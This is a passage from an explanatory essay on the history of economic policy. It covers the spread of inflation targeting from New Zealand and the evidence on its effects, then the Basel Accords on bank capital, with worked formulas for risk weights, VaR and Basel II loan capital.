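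Brash still believes that the target helped at the margin. His best evidence is an October 1990 newspaper article by the head of the Council of Trade Unions. The union leader thought the bank's goal too narrow, but argued that while the bank pursued it, unions would have to moderate their wage claims or more of their members would lose their jobs. He then campaigned for moderate settlements. Sherwin doubted that announcements had much effect on the public, who believed in low inflation once they had seen it for a while. He was more confident that the target had changed decisions inside the bank.

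Inflation had fallen below 2 per cent by the end of 1991, a year before the original deadline. It was falling in other rich countries too, but officials abroad could now point to a country that had set a target and met it.

### How the idea spread

Canada was next. Its finance minister, Michael Wilson, told the governor of the Bank of Canada, John Crow, to develop targets for reducing inflation. His department and the Bank announced them in February 1991, soon after a new sales tax had pushed up prices. When Crow met other central bankers in Basel the following month, they could not see why a prudent central bank would stake its reputation on a number it would probably miss. They had some grounds for doubt, since even a 65 per cent confidence interval for the inflation forecast extended well outside the target range. Inflation nevertheless fell to 1.5 per cent by 1992, helped by a recession.

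Britain adopted an inflation target because its previous policy had failed. Since 1990 it had belonged to the European exchange rate mechanism, which kept the pound within set limits against other European currencies. On 16 September 1992 heavy selling of the pound forced Britain out. About three weeks later the chancellor, Norman Lamont, announced a target range for inflation of 1 to 4 per cent. The Treasury still controlled interest rates, so Britain had an inflation target nearly five years before it had an independent central bank. Mervyn King, then the Bank of England's chief economist, later said that conversations with the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had influenced the idea, while the details were "home grown".

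Sweden abandoned its fixed exchange rate in November 1992 and announced a 2 per cent inflation target in January 1993, to apply from 1995. Finland announced a target in February 1993, after its own fixed exchange rate collapsed. Friedman's remark about crises and the ideas lying around fits these countries well, though the idea available to them was another country's recent practice rather than an economist's proposal.

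Some economists thought poorer countries could not copy inflation targeting. A 1998 paper from the International Monetary Fund set out preconditions that included an independent central bank, developed financial markets and the technical capacity to forecast inflation. Chile and Mexico then adopted targets successfully, and by 2006 two of the Fund's economists had concluded that countries did not need to meet a strict list of preconditions. Brash had reached the same view from experience, since in 1988 his bank had an inadequate economic model and no clear understanding of how interest rates affected prices.

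The Federal Reserve announced a 2 per cent inflation goal in January 2012, when New Zealand had been using a target for more than two decades. The Fed's chair, Ben Bernanke, had written about inflation targeting as a professor, and he is the clearest example of an academic bringing the idea into a government institution.

### How 2 per cent became the usual number

New Zealand's first inflation target range had a midpoint of 1 per cent. The country did not centre its range on 2 per cent until 2002, years after Canada and Sweden adopted that figure.

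| Date | New Zealand's target | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1988–90 | 0 to 2 per cent | Douglas's remark, plus an allowance for measurement error |
| 1996 | 0 to 3 per cent | A new coalition government wanted a wider range |
| 2002 | 1 to 3 per cent, on average over the medium term | Politicians and businesses complained that policy was holding back growth |
| 2012 | 1 to 3 per cent, with a focus on 2 | Expectations had drifted towards 3 |
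| 2018–19 | The same, plus an employment goal | A new Labour-led government |
| 2023 | Employment goal removed | A new National-led government |

McDermott and Williams report that in 2002 the Reserve Bank had no clear evidence that average inflation of 2 per cent would be better or worse for growth than 1.5 per cent. At 2 per cent a year, prices double about every 35 years, which Brash thinks is hardly price stability. Arthur Grimes, one of the policy's architects, told Kitco's *The mouse that roared* (2023) that zero was the obvious figure to aim for. Other economists want a higher target, because employers rarely cut wages in money terms and central banks cannot push interest rates far below zero. With 3 or 4 per cent inflation, real wages and real interest rates could fall further in a recession. But if a central bank raised its target, people would have a reason to expect it to do so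 again, and this probably does more to keep the target at 2 per cent than any calculation of the ideal rate.

### The theory catches up

In 1995 the American economist Carl Walsh asked what kind of contract would make a central banker keep inflation low. In Barro and Gordon's model, a government that wants output to exceed its normal level by k ends up with inflation of λak and no extra output. Walsh's contract adds a penalty of t for each percentage point of inflation, so the banker minimises

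π² + λ(y − y* − k)² + tπ

Average inflation is then λak − t/2, which is zero if t = 2λak. With the earlier values of λ = 1, a = 1 and k = 3, the penalty is 6. The banker produces no inflation on average, but if an oil shock cuts output by 3 points, the banker still allows 1.5 points of inflation to soften the fall, which is the amount society would want. Rogoff's conservative banker would allow only half a point. In this model, a contract removes the excess inflation without making the central bank respond too little to shocks.

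The Act's drafters took the idea of a governor's contract from the rules for other heads of public agencies. Thirkell-White, a political scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, notes that experts praised New Zealand's arrangements as a particularly pure example of the theory, and cites Walsh, but Walsh published his work more than five years after the Act.

Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist, dealt with a practical problem in 1997. Interest rates take a year or more to affect prices, so a central bank that waits for inflation to miss the target has waited too long. It should set interest rates so that its forecast of inflation, at the point when they will take effect, equals the target. Svensson also distinguished strict from flexible targeting. With a target of π*, a flexible central bank minimises

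(π − π*)² + λ(y − y*)²

while a strict one sets λ to zero and ignores output. The k in Barro and Gordon's version has gone, and with it the temptation to create surprise inflation.

The Reserve Bank had been learning much the same lesson by trial and error. In the mid-1990s it found that keeping inflation inside a narrow band could cause undesirable swings in the rest of the economy. It began to look six to eight quarters ahead instead of about four, and treated the target as a constant aim that it did not have to hit every quarter. In 2000 the government asked Svensson to review its system. He approved of the framework but recommended that a committee make the decisions. The government declined, and the governor kept sole authority until 2019.

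Several countries had been targeting inflation for years by 1997, when Bernanke and another American economist, Frederic Mishkin, described the practice as "constrained discretion". This became the usual description. A published target limits what a central bank may aim for, but officials still choose how to respond to events. Inflation targeting therefore falls between a fixed rule, such as Friedman's proposal for steady growth in the money supply, and complete discretion.

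### Did targets lower inflation?

Ball and Sheridan (2004), in *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?*, compared seven rich countries that adopted inflation targets in the 1990s with thirteen that did not. Between 1985 and the start of targeting, inflation averaged 5.8 per cent in the first group and 3.7 per cent in the second. Afterwards it averaged about 1.9 per cent in both. Inflation therefore fell 2.2 percentage points more in the countries with targets, which looks like a large benefit.

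Ball and Sheridan suspected regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. They compared it to baseball players who try sleeping next to their bats. Only poor hitters would be desperate enough to try this, and poor hitters tend to improve anyway, so the bats would appear to work. To allow for this, they estimated

change in inflation = a₀ + a₁D + a₂ × initial inflation

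where D is 1 for countries with a target and 0 for the rest. The estimated effect of targeting, a₁, shrank to −0.55 points, small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.14). Initial inflation accounted for most of the differences between countries. Ball and Sheridan also found no clear benefit for the stability of inflation, for economic growth or for long-term interest rates, which should have fallen if targets had lowered expected inflation.

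The economist Mark Gertler objected to both parts of the comparison in a comment published with the paper. If high inflation led countries to adopt targets, and the targets then brought inflation down, the targets' effect would appear in the regression as an effect of initial inflation. The two groups were also more alike than their labels suggested. Eight of the thirteen countries without targets later joined the euro, whose central bank follows a similar policy, and Gertler thought the Federal Reserve had been targeting inflation without saying so. Norway kept its currency stable against Sweden's, so it may have benefited from the Swedish target. Ball replied that he and Sheridan had tried many classifications without finding a significant effect. Geraats, an economist at Cambridge, later argued that their tests were too weak to detect an effect even if one existed.

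The comparison refutes the simple claim that inflation fell in these countries because they adopted targets. It cannot show that targets were useless, because it covers only twenty countries, most of which were trying to reduce inflation somehow. Works in Progress cites research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that found a more specific benefit: after a jump in inflation, expectations rose much less in countries with targets. A recent review, *An assessment of the performance of inflation targeting*, still concludes that the policy has received more credit than the evidence supports.

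### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

Ball and Sheridan thought that a repeat of their study in twenty-five or fifty years might find clear benefits, once central banks had faced a shock as large as those of the 1970s. A large shock came in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic and then Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted supplies of goods and energy. Annual inflation peaked in 2022 at 7.3 per cent in New Zealand, 9.1 per cent in the United States, 10.6 per cent in the euro area and 11.1 per cent in Britain. By then nearly every rich country had a target or something close to one, so there was no good comparison group. Long-term inflation expectations mostly stayed near 2 per cent, and inflation fell much faster than it had after the 1970s. Targets may have helped, but the disruptions to supply were also fading.

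In New Zealand the argument turned to the Reserve Bank's employment goal. Jacinda Ardern's Labour-led government had required the bank to support "maximum sustainable employment" alongside price stability, much as the ten critical submissions had wanted in 1989. A National-led government repealed that goal in December 2023, saying the bank should concentrate on inflation. The goal probably explains little of the rise in inflation, since inflation rose further in the euro area, where the central bank's primary duty is price stability.

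By 2022, the threat of dismissal also meant less than it had in 1989. Inflation was more than twice the top of the target range that year, but the Reserve Bank's outgoing board recommended Governor Adrian Orr for a second term. Orr now made decisions with a committee, and central banks around the world had missed their targets. Michael Reddell, who once ran the bank's monetary policy unit, writes in *Thinking about the MPC* that the recommendation finally discredited the system.

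Other central banks have revised their methods but kept the 2 per cent target. In 2020 the Federal Reserve decided that, after long periods of inflation below 2 per cent, it would aim for somewhat more than 2 per cent for a time. It dropped that approach in 2025. The European Central Bank adopted a symmetric 2 per cent target in 2021, treating inflation below the target as seriously as inflation above it, and confirmed the target in 2025. The Federal Reserve excluded the 2 per cent target from its 2025 review before the review began, and the Bank of Canada did the same for its 2026 review.

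## The first Basel Accord: a rule made by supervisors

The 1988 Basel Accord has no founding paper, unlike central bank independence and inflation targeting, though the laws on those did not always follow from the papers. The Accord required international banks to fund themselves with capital equal to at least 8 per cent of their risk-adjusted assets. Bank supervisors worked out the method over about fifteen years, and governments then bargained over the details. The agreement had no legal force, but more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s.

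### What bank capital does

A bank's capital is mainly the money its owners have put in, by buying shares and leaving profits in the business. The bank lends this money out along with its deposits rather than keeping it as cash. Suppose a bank has lent 100, using 95 from depositors and 5 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay 3, capital falls to 2 and the bank can still pay everyone it owes, but if they fail to repay 6, the bank is 1 short. Depositors who suspect a shortfall will try to withdraw their money before others do, and selling loans in a hurry to pay them will probably add to the bank's losses.

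Shareholders still have a reason to keep capital low. A profit of 1 is a 20 per cent return on capital of 5, but only 10 per cent on capital of 10. If the bank fails, shareholders lose only what they put in, and depositors or taxpayers bear the remaining losses.

By the early 1970s many banks had little capital. *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (Amrein, 2024) reports that the average ratio of capital to assets at Swiss banks halved between 1940 and 1970. The American ratio declined through the 1960s and fell quickly between 1971 and 1973. In Britain, official inquiries set up in 1929 and 1957 studied the banks but almost ignored their capital, probably because British banks had come through the 1930s without a crisis.

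### Supervisors start to meet

Franklin National Bank of New York collapsed in May 1974. A month later Herstatt, a small German bank, failed after speculating on currencies, and foreign banks that had dealt with it lost money. At the end of the year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, a group of rich countries, set up a committee of supervisors. It met in Basel at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, and became known as the Basel Committee.

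The Committee started modestly. The governors had considered an early warning system for banking crises, but according to The Conversation's *Banking's future depends on learning lessons from the past*, this shrank to "an informal sharing of gossip". Charles Goodhart, after whom Goodhart's law is named, later wrote the Committee's history. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* cites his finding that members deliberately cultivated a club atmosphere, which made compromise easier. They had no authority over any bank or government and never intended their conclusions to have legal force. The Committee's first important document, the Concordat of 1975, set out how countries should share responsibility for supervising a bank's foreign branches.

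Other groups had already begun work on measuring capital. Supervisors from the European Economic Community had been meeting informally since 1969, in what became the Groupe de Contact. After a European banking directive of 1977, an official advisory committee designed several ratios for monitoring banks. One compared capital with assets weighted by risk: 0 per cent for claims backed by governments on an approved list, 20 per cent for claims on banks in the same countries, and 100 per cent for nearly everything else. The committee set no minimum for this ratio. The Bank of England had its own system of weights by 1980. Several people sat on two or three of the European and Basel committees, and they introduced the method from one to another.

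These supervisors developed the idea themselves and already ran bank supervision, so they needed no intermediary to carry it from a university to a ministry. But they lacked a reason for governments to accept a common minimum capital requirement.

### Congress, Japan and a bilateral deal

In 1982, Latin American governments could not repay their loans, and several of the largest American banks were close to insolvency. The International Monetary Fund needed more money to lend to the debtors, and the United States needed a vote in Congress to contribute its share. Many members saw the contribution as a rescue for the banks. The chairman of the House Banking Committee said that, with millions unemployed, "an international bailout for adventurous U.S. bankers" would not be popular.

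*Banking on the public* (Blom, 2011) describes the bargain that followed, in which Congress would approve the money if the banks faced stricter rules. Paul Volcker, the chair of the Federal Reserve, warned against excessive regulation, and the supervisors offered a mild five-point plan with no formal capital standard. The banks rejected even that. They also successfully challenged the supervisors' legal power to set capital levels, which turned Congress firmly against them. A 1983 law imposed a capital standard on all American banks. To address the complaint that foreign competitors would gain an advantage, Congress also told the Federal Reserve to seek an international agreement. American bankers worried most about their Japanese competitors, which operated with much less capital.

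Volcker therefore had to promote a policy abroad that he had resisted in the United States. In 1984 he suggested a simple minimum for capital of 5 per cent of total assets, but the governors in Basel rejected it. An insider recalled that his plans were "greeted with a yawn". The Committee's earlier attempt at a common measure had accommodated every country by recognising six tiers of capital and seven categories of risk, so members had little reason to expect more from another attempt. They kept working on definitions and calculations but did not commit to a minimum.

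The Bank of England was more receptive. London had the largest presence of American banks in Europe, and the Americans had modelled their own draft weights on the British system. The two countries published a joint proposal on 8 January 1987, after three months of discussions, according to the Bank of England's *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987). The proposal contained five risk weights and promised a common minimum ratio, without yet giving a figure. It also gave a lower weight to bank loans with less than a year to run, a dividing line that the Bank of England and Federal Reserve's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) calls "admittedly arbitrary".

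The Bank of England hoped that Japan and the other Group of Ten countries would follow. The two governments could also press them, since they controlled access to New York and London. American authorities delayed licences for several Japanese banks, and Japan joined the talks although its finance ministry saw no need for its banks to hold more capital. Japanese banks owned large amounts of shares that had risen in value, and Japan wanted them to be able to count 70 per cent of the unrealised gains as capital. The three countries settled on 45 per cent in September 1987. At the share prices of the time, this was enough to give Japanese banks a capital ratio of 8 per cent. It also tied their capital to the stock market, which crashed between 1990 and 1992, just as the new standard was due to take full effect.

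Serious negotiation moved to the full Committee only after this. Markus Lusser of the Swiss National Bank complained that the method could make countries less willing to cooperate. But the members reached broad agreement by December 1987, less than a year after the British and American announcement, and the governors endorsed the final text in July 1988.

### The weights and the 8 per cent

The Accord, formally the Basle Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), used an older spelling of the city's name. It sorted a bank's assets into five classes with weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent. Multiplying each asset by its weight and adding up the results gives the bank's risk-weighted assets:

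required capital = 0.08 × (w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …)

where A is the amount of each asset and w its weight. For a small bank the calculation might look like this:

| Asset | Amount | Weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| Home mortgages | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Short-term loans to other banks | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Debt of a rich country's government | 100 | 0% | 0 |
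| Total | 350 | | 160 |

Under the Accord, the bank needs capital of 0.08 × 160 = 12.8, which is 3.7 per cent of its total assets. Volcker's 5 per cent would have required 17.5. If the bank moved all its company lending into government debt, the Accord's requirement would fall to 4.8, while Volcker's would stay the same.

The Committee preferred weights partly because a flat ratio requires as much capital for a government bond as for a risky loan, which gives banks less reason to hold safe assets that they can sell quickly. Weights also made it easier to include promises that do not appear as loans on a balance sheet, such as guarantees. But somebody had to choose the weights, and the Committee acknowledged that "broad-brush judgements" were inevitable.

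At least half the required capital had to be shareholders' money and published reserves, known as tier 1. Tier 2 could include weaker forms of capital, which accommodated most countries' practices: long-term debt that ranks behind deposits for the British and Americans, hidden reserves for the Swiss, general loan-loss reserves for the French and share gains for the Japanese. One unnamed member, probably West Germany, recorded in a footnote that it still thought only tier 1 should count.

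The Accord set the minimum ratio at 8 per cent, but earlier proposals were higher. Amrein cites 10 per cent in 1985 and 9 per cent in 1987. The Committee's calculations showed that French and Japanese banks would fall short, and that British and American banks would need to count their long-term debt. Goodhart thought that 8 per cent "emerged naturally", because most banks already had ratios of around 7 to 10 per cent. In the Accord, the Committee attributed the figure to consultations and preliminary testing, and did not derive it from an estimate of how much banks might lose in a crisis. Like New Zealand's first inflation target, the minimum was set at a level that could be reached by the deadline, which for banks was the end of 1992.

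The Committee changed some of the weights as a result of consultation between December 1987 and July 1988. The half weight for mortgages had covered only owner-occupied homes, and the Committee extended it to rented ones because few people in some member countries owned their homes. It also created a favoured group of countries, mainly the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies. Debt issued by these countries' governments could have a weight of zero, while foreign-currency loans to other governments, which were not represented on the Committee, had a weight of 100 per cent. The Basle Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence* calls the distinction "arbitrary" and notes that banking associations in all the Group of Ten countries had asked for one.

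### A shared problem or a cost for rivals

Political scientists disagree about why the Accord happened. Ethan Kapstein gave the standard early account in works including *Supervising International Banks* (1991). As Blom summarises it, banking had become international while supervision remained national, and supervisors cooperated to close the gap. A country that raised its capital requirements alone would have put its own banks at a disadvantage, so everyone could gain by raising them together.

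Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, deny that everyone gained from the Accord. In their view, American politicians wanted to regulate their banks for domestic reasons and used the Accord to shift income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other countries agreed only because the United States used its financial power to take away the option of keeping the existing arrangement.

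The dates support Oatley and Nabors's account of how the agreement came about. The supervisors had understood the problem for years, and the governors turned down a common minimum in 1984. They accepted one after the two largest financial centres had agreed on terms and implied that outsiders might lose access. But Japan won a concession large enough to protect its banks for the time being, and Blom's interviews with people involved contradict the claim that the Americans succeeded in pushing costs onto competitors. The stronger claim, that the agreement produced no joint gains, is also hard to accept. Banks lend to one another across borders, so each country benefits if other countries' banks are less likely to fail.

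Kapstein's account better explains the accord's content. By the time Congress created the pressure, European and Basel supervisors had spent years developing risk weights, so neither Congress nor the banks had to invent a method. This resembles Kingdon's picture of a slow policy stream and a sudden political one, except that the political pressure began in one country and had to be extended to others.

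### How an informal agreement became law

The Accord began as soft law, and the Committee left each country to decide how to apply it, with or without legislation. In the United States, the OCC, the federal supervisor of national banks, published its final regulation on 27 January 1989, according to the agency's 2022 history. The European Community passed two directives in 1989 that wrote most of the Accord into European law. The directives also extended it beyond the international banks the Committee had in mind, because European rules covered credit institutions generally. By September 1993 the Committee could confirm that the Group of Ten's main international banks met the minimum.

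The Accord's spread beyond those countries is harder to explain, since the Committee could not enforce it and made no systematic effort to promote it beyond sending it to supervisors around the world. One reason was access to foreign markets. In 1991 Congress ordered a comparison of foreign capital standards with the Accord, which the Federal Reserve and Treasury published as the *Capital Equivalency Report* (1992). Banks that wanted to operate in the United States therefore had a reason to want their home countries to comply. Another reason was reputation. A single published capital ratio let investors and other banks compare institutions they knew little about, and supervisors wanted to be seen enforcing the standard. Some governments had made their central banks independent for similar reasons.

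Adoption did not show that the standard suited every country. *From Basel to bailouts* (2015) argues that most European countries had kept their banks safe since the Second World War with many tools, including limits on entry, rules on liquidity and close supervision by officials with wide discretion. The Accord focused attention on capital and on one risk, that borrowers would not repay.

### Banks learn the weights

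A loan to a secure, profitable company and a loan to one close to bankruptcy both had a weight of 100 per cent. A bank had to hold the same capital against both, but the riskier loan earned more interest, so the bank had a reason to prefer it.

If the bank in the table has exactly 12.8 of capital and sells the safest 50 of its company loans to buy government debt, its risk-weighted assets fall to 110 and its capital ratio rises from 8 to 11.6 per cent. It can then sell the government debt and lend the 50 to weaker companies. This returns the ratio to 8 per cent, but the bank is now more likely to fail than it was at the start.

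Banks could do this on a large scale through securitisation, bundling loans and selling investors the right to the repayments. By March 1998 the ten largest American banks had securitised non-mortgage loans worth more than a quarter of their total risk-weighted loans. Securitisation has other uses, including raising money cheaply, so not all of this was avoidance. But as early as 1992 one banker told an interviewer that many of the new financial instruments existed mainly to get around regulation.

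Credit lines offered banks a simpler opportunity. A bank that promised to lend to a company on request at any time in the next 366 days had to count half the amount as already lent, but if the promise lasted 364 days, it counted none of it.

This was an example of Goodhart's law. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a study by the Committee's own researchers, found that avoidance was "large and growing rapidly", especially at the largest banks, and that it was making some reported capital ratios less meaningful.

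## Basel II and III: letting banks measure their own risk

By the mid-1990s banks were exploiting the crude risk weights of the 1988 Accord, and supervisors wanted capital requirements to follow risk more closely. Large banks already measured risk with statistical models, built partly on academic finance, and argued that the rules should use these models. The Basel Committee agreed to this for trading in 1996 and, in a more limited form, for lending in 2004. The rules drew on research in unusual detail, but the banks that brought that research to regulators were the ones whose capital requirements it would determine.

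### Value-at-risk

Value-at-risk, or VaR, is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small stated probability over a stated period. Suppose a bank has a position worth 100 million, and the standard deviation of its daily changes in value is 1 per cent. If the changes follow a normal distribution, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing more than 2.33 standard deviations in a day, or 2.33 million. If each day's change is also independent of the last, the standard deviation grows with the square root of time, so over ten days

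VaR = 100 million × 0.01 × 2.33 × √10 ≈ 7.4 million

A bank can estimate the combined risk of thousands of positions from their volatilities and correlations, much as the economist Harry Markowitz did for share portfolios in 1952. J.P. Morgan's chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, wanted a single page each afternoon showing how much the bank might lose by the next day. In October 1994 the bank published its method, called RiskMetrics, and gave away the market data needed to use it.

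The Committee proposed fixed charges for trading risks in 1993. Large banks objected that the charges gave too little credit for diversification, and that they would have to run a second, cruder system just for their supervisors. The Committee gave way in the Market Risk Amendment of January 1996, only fifteen months after RiskMetrics was released. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* records that the Amendment was the first rule to let banks use internal models, meaning their own statistical models, once a supervisor had accepted them.

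Supervisors required banks to hold capital of at least three times their ten-day VaR at 99 per cent, so a VaR of 7.4 million meant about 22 million of capital. The multiplier allowed for errors in the model and for larger losses than a normal distribution implies. Supervisors also compared each bank's one-day VaR with its results over about 250 trading days. If the 99 per cent figure is accurate, losses should exceed it on two or three of those days. Supervisors raised the multiplier to 4 for banks whose losses exceeded it on ten or more. This check works because trading results arrive every day. Estimates of loan risk are harder to check, since a bank may wait years to learn whether they were right.

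### A formula for loans

Under Basel II, which the Basel Committee proposed in 1999 and published in June 2004, banks with a supervisor's approval estimated the risk of each borrower, and a fixed formula turned the estimates into capital requirements. Banks could not set these requirements with their own models of a whole loan portfolio. The Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) traces the formula to three pieces of research.

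Robert Merton's 1974 model treats a company as defaulting when its assets are worth less than it owes. Oldrich Vasicek extended this to a portfolio of loans. Each borrower's assets depend partly on the economy and partly on the borrower's own luck. In a portfolio of many small loans, the luck averages out, so only the economy matters. Michael Gordy, an economist at the Federal Reserve, then showed that essentially only a model like this one, with a single common factor, makes the capital needed for a loan independent of the bank's other loans. The Committee wanted that property because assessing each loan against the whole portfolio would have been too complex for most banks and supervisors. It chose the model for this practical reason and said it did not think the model was better than others.

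For a loan to a company, the required capital as a share of the loan is

K = LGD × [N((G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R)) − PD] × (1 + (M − 2.5)b) / (1 − 1.5b)

- PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year in average conditions. The bank estimates it.
- LGD, loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank loses if the borrower defaults. Banks using the advanced version estimate this too.
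- G turns a probability into a position on the normal curve, and N turns a position back into a probability. G(PD) marks how far the borrower's assets must fall before it defaults. G(0.999), which is 3.09, stands for an economy so bad that it should occur once in a thousand years.
- R measures how strongly borrowers depend on the economy. It falls from 0.24 for the safest companies towards 0.12 for the riskiest.
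- M is the loan's remaining life in years, and b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 ln PD)². Together they raise the requirement for longer loans.

The N term is therefore the share of such borrowers that would default in the thousand-year downturn. The formula subtracts PD because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses from interest and reserves. Multiplying K by 12.5, the inverse of 8 per cent, gives the risk weight.

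For a loan with an LGD of 45 per cent and 2.5 years to run, the calculation depends on the bank's estimate of PD as follows:

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 0.193 | 0.213 |
| Default rate in the severe downturn | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that downturn, as a share of the loan | 6.3% | 4.4% |
| The same, less ordinary losses | 5.9% | 4.2% |
| Capital K, after the adjustment for maturity | 7.4% | 5.6% |
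| Risk weight | 92% | 70% |

The published table of *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019) gives risk weights of 92.32 and 69.61 per cent for these loans, so a bank that halves its estimate of the probability of default (PD) can make about a third more of them with the same capital. Halving its estimate of loss given default (LGD) helps even more, because the capital requirement (K) is proportional to it.

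A supervisor would have trouble telling which estimate was right. Under the model behind the formula, if the true probability of default is 1 per cent, then in about half of all years fewer than 0.5 per cent of borrowers will default, because a few very bad years pull up the average. A bank could sincerely cite several good years to support an estimate that was half the true figure.

The banks' figures also influenced the formula. For mortgages and other loans to individuals, the Basel Committee "reverse engineered" the correlations from supervisors' records of past losses and from the amounts of capital that large international banks already thought they needed. It lowered the correlation for companies with annual sales below €50 million, although it described the evidence as "not completely conclusive". Politicians in Germany, which has many such companies, had pressed for easier treatment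 of them. At a PD of 1 per cent, a loan to a company with sales of €5 million has a risk weight of 72 per cent instead of 92 per cent.

### The warning of 2001

When the Committee asked for comments, *An Academic Response to Basel II* (Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues, 2001) attacked the whole approach. It argued that the models treat risk like the weather, as something that traders' behaviour does not affect. A model estimated when few banks acted on it may stop describing the market once they all do. This objection is related to Goodhart's law, and Charles Goodhart was one of the paper's seven authors.

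For example, if market volatility doubles to 2 per cent a day, VaR doubles for the bank with the 100 million position, and its capital requirement rises from 22 million to 44 million. If it has no capital to spare, it must sell half the position. If other banks have similar positions and models, they sell too, prices fall further, and measured volatility rises again. Each bank is acting prudently by its own figures, but together they deepen the crisis. *An Academic Response to Basel II* concluded that VaR could cause crashes that would not otherwise have happened. It also warned that standard models underestimate how often different assets fall together.

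The same problem arises more slowly in lending. When a recession raises a company's PD from 0.5 to 2 per cent, its risk weight rises from 70 to 115 per cent, just as the bank is losing money on other loans. Taylor and Goodhart (2004) wrote in *Procyclicality and volatility in the financial system* that measuring each bank's risk more accurately might therefore lead to larger swings in the economy. Danielsson (2003) thought Basel II could increase risk for individual banks and the whole system, although he accepted that tying capital to risk was intuitively appealing.

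The Committee took some precautions. Banks had to run stress tests and base LGD on a downturn, and the formula's correlation falls as borrowers weaken, which makes capital rise less steeply. But feedback arises between banks in the market, while a capital rule applies to one bank at a time, and the critics had no ready formula to replace the Committee's. Supervisors had already spent years on the project, partly because banks were plainly getting around the old Accord. Large banks had paid for new systems and expected lower capital requirements in return. These are probably the main reasons the warning changed so little.

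Results published in 2006 from a trial at 26 American banks suggested that Basel II would cut their required capital by 15.5 per cent overall. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which would have to pay depositors if banks failed, insisted on keeping the separate American limit on total borrowing.

### What 2007 to 2009 tested

The financial crisis was not a good test of Basel II, because European banks were only starting to use the new formula and American banks were still under the old credit rules. Banks had, however, been using VaR for a decade.

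In August 2007, several hedge funds that used similar statistical methods lost money together as they sold the same shares. David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, explained the losses at his firm's funds by "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, a single move of that size should not happen in the lifetime of the universe. More plausibly, the assumed distribution was wrong, and the funds' own selling had changed the actual one, as the 2001 paper had warned. Banks made a related mistake with mortgage securities, many of which they held in their trading books. The banks' models were based almost entirely on data from calm years, so they set very low capital requirements for securities that later lost much of their value.

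In June 2007 the supervisor of Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, approved the bank's use of its own risk estimates under Basel II, which lowered its required capital. In July the bank announced a 30 per cent increase in its interim dividend. In September its depositors queued in the street to withdraw their savings. The immediate problem was that the bank had run out of short-term funding from other investors, not its mortgages. But the approval had encouraged it to pay out capital just before it needed more.

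### Whether banks could be trusted to measure

After the crisis, many investors stopped believing banks' reported capital ratios. The Committee investigated and, according to the Bank for International Settlements, found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated risk-weighted assets. In a 2013 exercise, the Committee asked 32 large banks to assess the same borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move some banks' capital ratios from 10 per cent to 8 or 12.

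The same exercise partly supports the models' defenders. Most banks were within one percentage point of 10 per cent, and up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from differences in what they owned. Different estimates also do not prove manipulation, because honest banks can disagree about borrowers that rarely default.

The findings on German lending are harder to explain innocently. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig compared loans for which banks used their own risk estimates with loans still under fixed risk weights. Borrowers in the first group defaulted more often than the banks had told their supervisors to expect. The banks also charged these borrowers higher interest, which suggests that loan officers knew the loans were riskier than the reported figures indicated.

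The case for risk-sensitive rules holds even if supervisors do not fully trust banks. The 1988 Accord gave all company loans the same weight, which rewarded banks for choosing riskier borrowers. Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, adds in *Capital Rules for the Real Economy* that setting requirements too high for low-risk activities pushes them to firms that supervisors watch less closely. Her argument supports distinguishing between risks, but supervisors can do that with fixed weights instead of the banks' own numbers.

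Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it oversees. Basel II allowed a less obvious form of it by letting banks measure their own risk. *The Supervisory Approach* (Ward, 2002) had already criticised the growing reliance on banks' own estimates while Basel II was being negotiated. Banks could reduce the assets to which the minimum ratio of 8 per cent applied, without persuading anyone to lower the ratio itself. This required no conspiracy, because banks had data and expertise that supervisors could not match. AI developers have the same advantage when they test their own models.

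### Basel III

The Committee announced higher capital standards in September 2010, two years after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and G20 leaders endorsed them in November. Basel III kept the 8 per cent minimum for total capital but raised the minimum for ordinary shareholders' equity from 2 to 4.5 per cent of risk-weighted assets. It also added an equity buffer of 2.5 per cent. A bank that falls into the buffer may keep operating but must limit dividends and bonuses. The largest banks need more equity, and national authorities can add a further buffer during credit booms. Other rules require banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. A shortage of such assets had brought down Northern Rock.

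Basel III also limits the damage a bad risk estimate can do. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3 per cent of total assets and similar commitments, whatever their risk weights. A bank with assets of 350 and risk-weighted assets of 160 needs equity of 11.2 under the 7 per cent standard and capital of 10.5 under the leverage ratio. If it moves 100 from company loans into government debt, its risk-weighted assets fall to 60 and the first requirement drops to 4.2, but the leverage ratio still requires 10.5. The leverage ratio is close to Volcker's rejected rule of 1984, though at 3 per cent instead of 5.

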